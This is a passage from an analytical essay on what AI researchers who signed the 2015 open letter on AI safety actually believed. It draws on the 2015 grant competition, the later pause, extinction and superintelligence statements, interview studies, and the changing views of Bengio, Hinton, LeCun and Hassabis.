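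AI and the public argument about it had changed by the time of the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and two widely publicised letters on AI safety. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved thirteen years closer. Researchers' opinions on danger may also have changed between 2015 and 2023, so the 2023 results are not a safe guide to what they believed in 2015.

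The growth in support for safety research is also hard to interpret because respondents said whether it should have more priority than it had at the time, and much more safety research was being done in 2023 than in 2016. A researcher who asked for "more" in both years therefore wanted a larger effort the second time. Someone who asked for "more" in January 2015, when the field was tiny, might have been satisfied with a few dozen people working on it.

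Even the 2016 survey is imperfect evidence of what researchers believed in January 2015. Its respondents had since seen sixteen months of headlines about the letter, Musk's gift and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beating a champion at the board game Go. Those events may have made some of them more worried, and the exaggerated coverage may have made others more dismissive.

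## What signatories funded, worked on and signed later

On 15 January 2015, four days after the letter came out, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them.

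Musk cited the signers only to support the claim about research, although he feared much worse himself. His $10 million donation is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature, but only of his own conviction, which was already well known. The grant competition he paid for is more informative about the other signers, because it gave them a chance to work on the problems they had called important.

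### The 2015 grant competition

Most of the money was for technical research on AI, and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015). By the end of March, the Future of Life Institute (2015) had received about 300 applications asking for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. At the start of July, the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy over up to three years. About one applicant in eight won a grant, and the average was around $190,000.

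Researchers submitted three hundred applications at short notice, which suggests that the field took the subject seriously, though the prospect of money also gave unworried researchers a reason to apply. André Platzer, for example, proposed to extend KeYmaera, a program he had already built for proving the safety of machines such as aircraft collision-avoidance systems. This is useful safety research, and he could have wanted funding for it whether or not he expected anyone to lose control of AI.

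Open Philanthropy, whose staff followed the grant competition closely, reported that several strong applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds and that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and the staff suspected that these sums were too small to justify the paperwork, though they never learned the applicants' reasons. If they were right, some well-funded researchers were interested in safety, but not enough to complete the paperwork for a small grant.

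The institute did not divide the grants into long-term and near-term work in its announcement. The project summaries are in alphabetical order, which is unrelated to their subjects, so the first 20 (from Alex Aiken to Francesca Rossi) are a reasonable sample.

| Subject of the project | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI at or above human level | 6 | Keeping self-improving systems trustworthy; forecasting human-level AI |
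| Giving increasingly capable systems human values or oversight | 3 | Learning what people want from their imperfect choices |
| Other topics, mostly systems in use or expected soon | 11 | Legal liability; autonomous weapons; errors in image recognition |

Long-term control and forecasting therefore made up between 30% and 45% of the sample, depending on whether the middle group counts as long-term. This was fairly close to the balance in the research document, where long-term topics took up 39% of the words. The long-term share of the money was probably higher, since Bostrom alone received $1.5 million, over a fifth of the total, for a research centre on AI strategy and policy. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the letter, received $69,000 for a project on AI and the future of work.

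The organisers again tried to keep the two camps together. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, released the week a new Terminator film opened, Tegmark said such stories were harmful mainly because they distracted from the real problems AI would pose.

### How little the signers' own research changed

The institute's list of prominent signatories begins with 35 people who worked in AI, from Stuart Russell to Nick Hay, a doctoral student at Berkeley. At least five of them won money in the competition: Russell, Dietterich, Rossi, David Parkes of Harvard, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Some proposed projects close to their existing work. Parkes, for example, worked on the economics of systems with many participants and proposed applying it to large numbers of interacting AI systems.

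Dietterich described his project as a departure from earlier research, which had taught machines to handle uncertainties their designers knew about. He wanted methods for situations nobody had foreseen. His system would detect unfamiliar situations, rule out unsafe actions before looking for the best one, and ask people for help. Self-driving cars need this as much as superhuman machines do, so the project fit his view that the risk of losing control was very small. Russell went furthest in addressing that risk. He led a project on how machines could learn human values, and in 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of superhuman AI.

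Few signers can have followed him. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, cite a Time magazine estimate that only 80 to 120 people in the world were working full-time in early 2023 on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The figures from the weapons letter suggested that about 1,050 of the first 7,000 signers were AI and robotics researchers. On that figure, 120 alignment researchers would be only 11% of the researchers who signed, even if all 120 had signed in 2015. The true share must be lower, because many of the 120 were too young to have been researchers in 2015.

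This comparison leaves out people who worked on safety part-time, and people who studied reliability, law or employment without calling it alignment. Signers also weren't asked to do the research themselves, and a chemist can support cancer research while continuing to study batteries. But someone who thinks a problem is among the most important in the world, and has the right skills to work on it, has a strong reason to change fields. So few did that belief in the priority claim seems to have been rare among the AI researchers who signed. This is much weaker evidence about the risk claim, since people often stay in their jobs while believing that something has a small chance of going terribly wrong.

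### Stronger sentences

In January 2017 the institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles for AI. One is that risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", need planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". The 2015 letter had not mentioned catastrophic or existential risks. Expected impact is probability multiplied by loss, but the principle doesn't give the probability. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a billion could therefore sign it and still recommend spending almost nothing. On the earlier illustrative figure of $100 trillion for the loss, that sceptic's expected loss is $100,000, about half of an average grant from the 2015 competition.

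The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) was much more demanding. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", let machines flood them with propaganda, or automate away all the jobs. It also demanded new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, marks to identify machine-made content, and public money for safety research. Signers therefore had to accept, or overlook, a wide range of policies.

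Two months later, the Center for AI Safety asked people to sign its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The non-profit kept it short so that people who disagreed about everything else could still sign. The statement calls for no particular policy, but it comes close to stating both the risk claim and the priority claim, so the sceptic who could sign the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principle without reservation could not honestly sign it.

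The last of the four was the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The introduction listed human extinction among several concerns, including economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, so people could have signed for reasons other than extinction. Signers also disagreed about what they were demanding. The Daily Beast reported that Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

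### Who signed which

The table covers the same 35 AI researchers from the top of the 2015 list. The second column of signatures comes from the names published by the Center for AI Safety, and the third comes from the Future of Life Institute's announcement. "No" means the person is known not to have signed, and a question mark means the signature is unconfirmed.

| 2015 signer | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
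|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hinton | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Hassabis | No | Yes | ? |
| Legg | ? | Yes | ? |
| Suleyman | ? | Yes | ? |
| Sutskever | ? | Yes | ? |
| Norvig | ? | Yes | ? |
| Horvitz | ? | Yes | ? |
| Selman | ? | Yes | ? |
| Steinhardt | ? | Yes | ? |
| LeCun | No | No | ? |

The other 23, among them Dietterich, Etzioni, Rossi and Walsh, would have question marks in all three columns.

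At least 11 of the 35 (31%) signed a 2023 statement that extinction from AI deserved the same priority as nuclear war. Several of them, including Selman and Horvitz, had sounded much less worried around the time of the 2015 letter. Their 2023 signatures don't establish what they meant by signing in 2015, because they may have changed their minds during eight years of rapid progress, or they may always have thought a small risk of extinction worth a great deal of effort.

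Even the extinction statement did not fully show what its signers believed. Suleyman signed it but was still calling existential risk a distraction that year. Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he had thought hard before signing and would have liked an extra sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. He said he had no idea what the percentage was, only that it wasn't zero, which is a weaker claim than the statement he signed.

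### What a missing name can mean

A missing name says less than a signature does, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 40% of researchers who are worried about catastrophe would sign the extinction statement, along with 4% of the unworried. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a researcher is worried should become 91% confident on seeing the signature. If the researcher did not sign, the confidence should fall only to

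0.6 / (0.6 + 0.96) ≈ 38%,

because most worried researchers would not have signed either. They may have missed the email, disliked the organisers, or had an employer who disapproved.

A missing signature is even weaker evidence when a letter also makes a policy demand. If people must also favour a six-month pause to sign, perhaps only 10% of the worried and 1% of the unworried will sign. A missing name then lowers the chance that someone is worried only from 50% to about 48%.

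Hassabis and Yudkowsky both refused to sign the pause letter, though both were worried about AI. Hassabis thought a six-month pause would achieve nothing unless the whole world, including China, took part and someone checked compliance. He also argued that a long pause could make things worse, because computer chips would keep improving and many more people could then build powerful systems when it ended. Two months after the letter, he signed the statement on extinction. Yudkowsky, who was more alarmed than almost anyone on the 2015 list, refused because he wanted governments to shut down the most advanced AI development altogether.

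Some statements also limit who may sign. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they did not ask any company to slow down now. They were concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Willison (2026) names Ilya Sutskever among the signers. He was a Google researcher when he signed the 2015 letter and later became chief scientist of OpenAI. Most of the professors on the 2015 list could not have signed the 2026 statement, because they did not work for one of these companies.

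A copy of the list made on the day of release (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) also includes Tom Schaul of Google, another 2015 signer, and Krakovna, who had helped to found the institute behind the 2015 letter. Of the 1,134 signers on the list, 267, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names. This gives some support to Russell's old suspicion that researchers say less in public than they think. The signers also differed in their views. Many added comments, and The Decoder concluded from these that signing did not mean agreement.

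### Why people signed the pause letter

Nobody systematically asked the signers of the 2015 letter why they had signed. Struckman and Kupiec, two computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked signers of the pause letter within weeks of its release. They wrote to the first hundred signers whose email addresses were public and to nearly all the early signers connected with their university. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%, and interviewed 21 people. The respondents included professors of computer science and law, active researchers and company heads.

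The text of the pause letter did not reliably show why these people signed it. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several did not think a pause was the right step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One signer, who stayed anonymous, had not read the whole letter. Vardi, who had also signed in 2015, "disagreed with almost every line".

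They signed because they wanted somebody to pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had regulators in mind and said that they would make a difference, while a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist in Vancouver, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Vardi valued it as the first public statement by many industry leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

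Struckman and Kupiec found that a large majority of the signers they interviewed did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. They worried more about false information, fraud, lost jobs, weapons, and the power of a few companies. Vardi said "Doomsday is not upon us" and declined to say whether it was coming. His answer fits the employment project for which he took Musk's money in 2015. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that nobody should develop powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. He also thought the letter was meant to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground", which is how Tegmark had described the aim of the 2015 letter.

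The sample is small, and the three quarters who did not reply may have had other reasons for signing. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course and let the interviewees approve how it represented them, which may have softened some of the opinions it reports. Still, fear of extinction could have been the usual motive only if it was far more common among those who did not reply than among those who did.

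The 2015 letter was so mild that its signers probably accepted more of its text than Vardi did of the pause letter. But most of the signers interviewed in 2023 did not share the fears set out in the pause letter, which warned of losing control of civilisation. There is even less reason to attribute such fears to people who signed the 2015 letter, which did not mention them.

### How Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

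Bengio has described his earlier beliefs in more detail than any other prominent signer. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled that for most of his career he had not thought about how people might misuse his work, and had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman machines. When he read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*, about four years after signing the 2015 letter, he followed the argument intellectually but didn't feel that it concerned his own career.

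His reasons for setting the danger aside were common in the field. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and that society would gain a great deal from weaker systems first. Safeguards for human-level AI seemed hard to design because it would probably work quite differently from the systems of the day. He thought existential risk deserved attention but would be relevant only in the distant future. He was glad that some people studied AI safety and "quite content to continue on my course" of making machines reason better.

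Here he makes the research claim without the priority claim, although advocates had cited his signature as evidence of much more. People can remember their past views as neater than they were, and the essay focuses on the years around 2019, not the week he signed. But the account is consistent with his 2016 interview, and if Russell's book made him more aware of the danger, he was presumably less aware of it in 2015.

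Bengio changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language and how often it appeared to reason. GPT-4 was better still, probably with more computing power and more or better data but little change in the basic design. He cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also came to think that machines with human-level principles of intelligence would quickly surpass people, because computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. After reading further about safety, he concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

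Bengio signed both the 2015 letter and the later pause letter. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post from April 2023, he explained that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and wrote, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago." By his own estimate, then, he would probably not have signed the pause letter in 2022, seven years after signing the first letter. That remark counts against using his later signatures to interpret his first.

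Even in April 2023, he stressed disinformation, threats to democracy and the concentration of power, and extinction was not his main reason. He distanced himself from much of what others had written about existential risk. He thought the greater and more likely danger was what people might do with such tools out of bad intentions or ignorance of the consequences. Less than two months later, he signed the statement on extinction. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 he was warning that AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks within a few years, and that he wanted scientists to work out first how to design systems that cannot harm people.

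Hinton changed his mind mostly about timing. In 2015 he had expected AI "no sooner than 2070", 55 years away. *Yoshua Bengio*, a page in a wiki about Scott Alexander's later blog, quotes a March 2023 television interview in which Hinton said he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years off but now thought it might be "20 years or less". He also said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

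He had told Bostrom in 2015 that he was in the hopeless camp, so he already believed well before 2023 that controlling a more intelligent machine might be hard. But he saw it as a problem for 2070, and a problem that distant is easy to leave to others. The campaign group PauseAI quotes him as saying that it might be sensible to stop developing such systems "if you take the existential risk seriously, as I now do". The word "now" suggests that he had not previously taken the risk seriously enough to draw that conclusion.

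### LeCun and the founders of DeepMind

LeCun had the same evidence as his two colleagues but did not change his position as they did. After his name appeared among the signers of the pause letter, he publicly denied signing it. When the extinction statement came out, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that two of the three pioneers headed the list of signers and that LeCun was missing from it. The statement demanded no policy and LeCun had often explained his views, so his absence is one of the few that indicate disagreement.

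Hassabis told Mallaby he agreed with LeCun that there was probably a safe way to build advanced AI, but not that people would therefore build it that way. He said nobody yet knew what the safe way was, and even if LeCun found it, nothing would stop half the world from using a different one. LeCun's earlier comparison with a car that has no brakes has the same weakness, because it works only if every engineer knows better than to build one.

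The four men still held different positions in 2025 and 2026. LeCun still argued that large language models would not lead to human-level AI and that engineers could build safe behaviour into whatever did. Hassabis, in Mallaby's book, called himself a cautious optimist who suspected the risk was significant but expected things to go well if researchers had enough time. Legg still gave even odds of a basic form of artificial general intelligence by 2028, the date he had named in 2011. Suleyman, who by then ran AI at Microsoft, had set up a team to build a superintelligence that he said must remain under human control.
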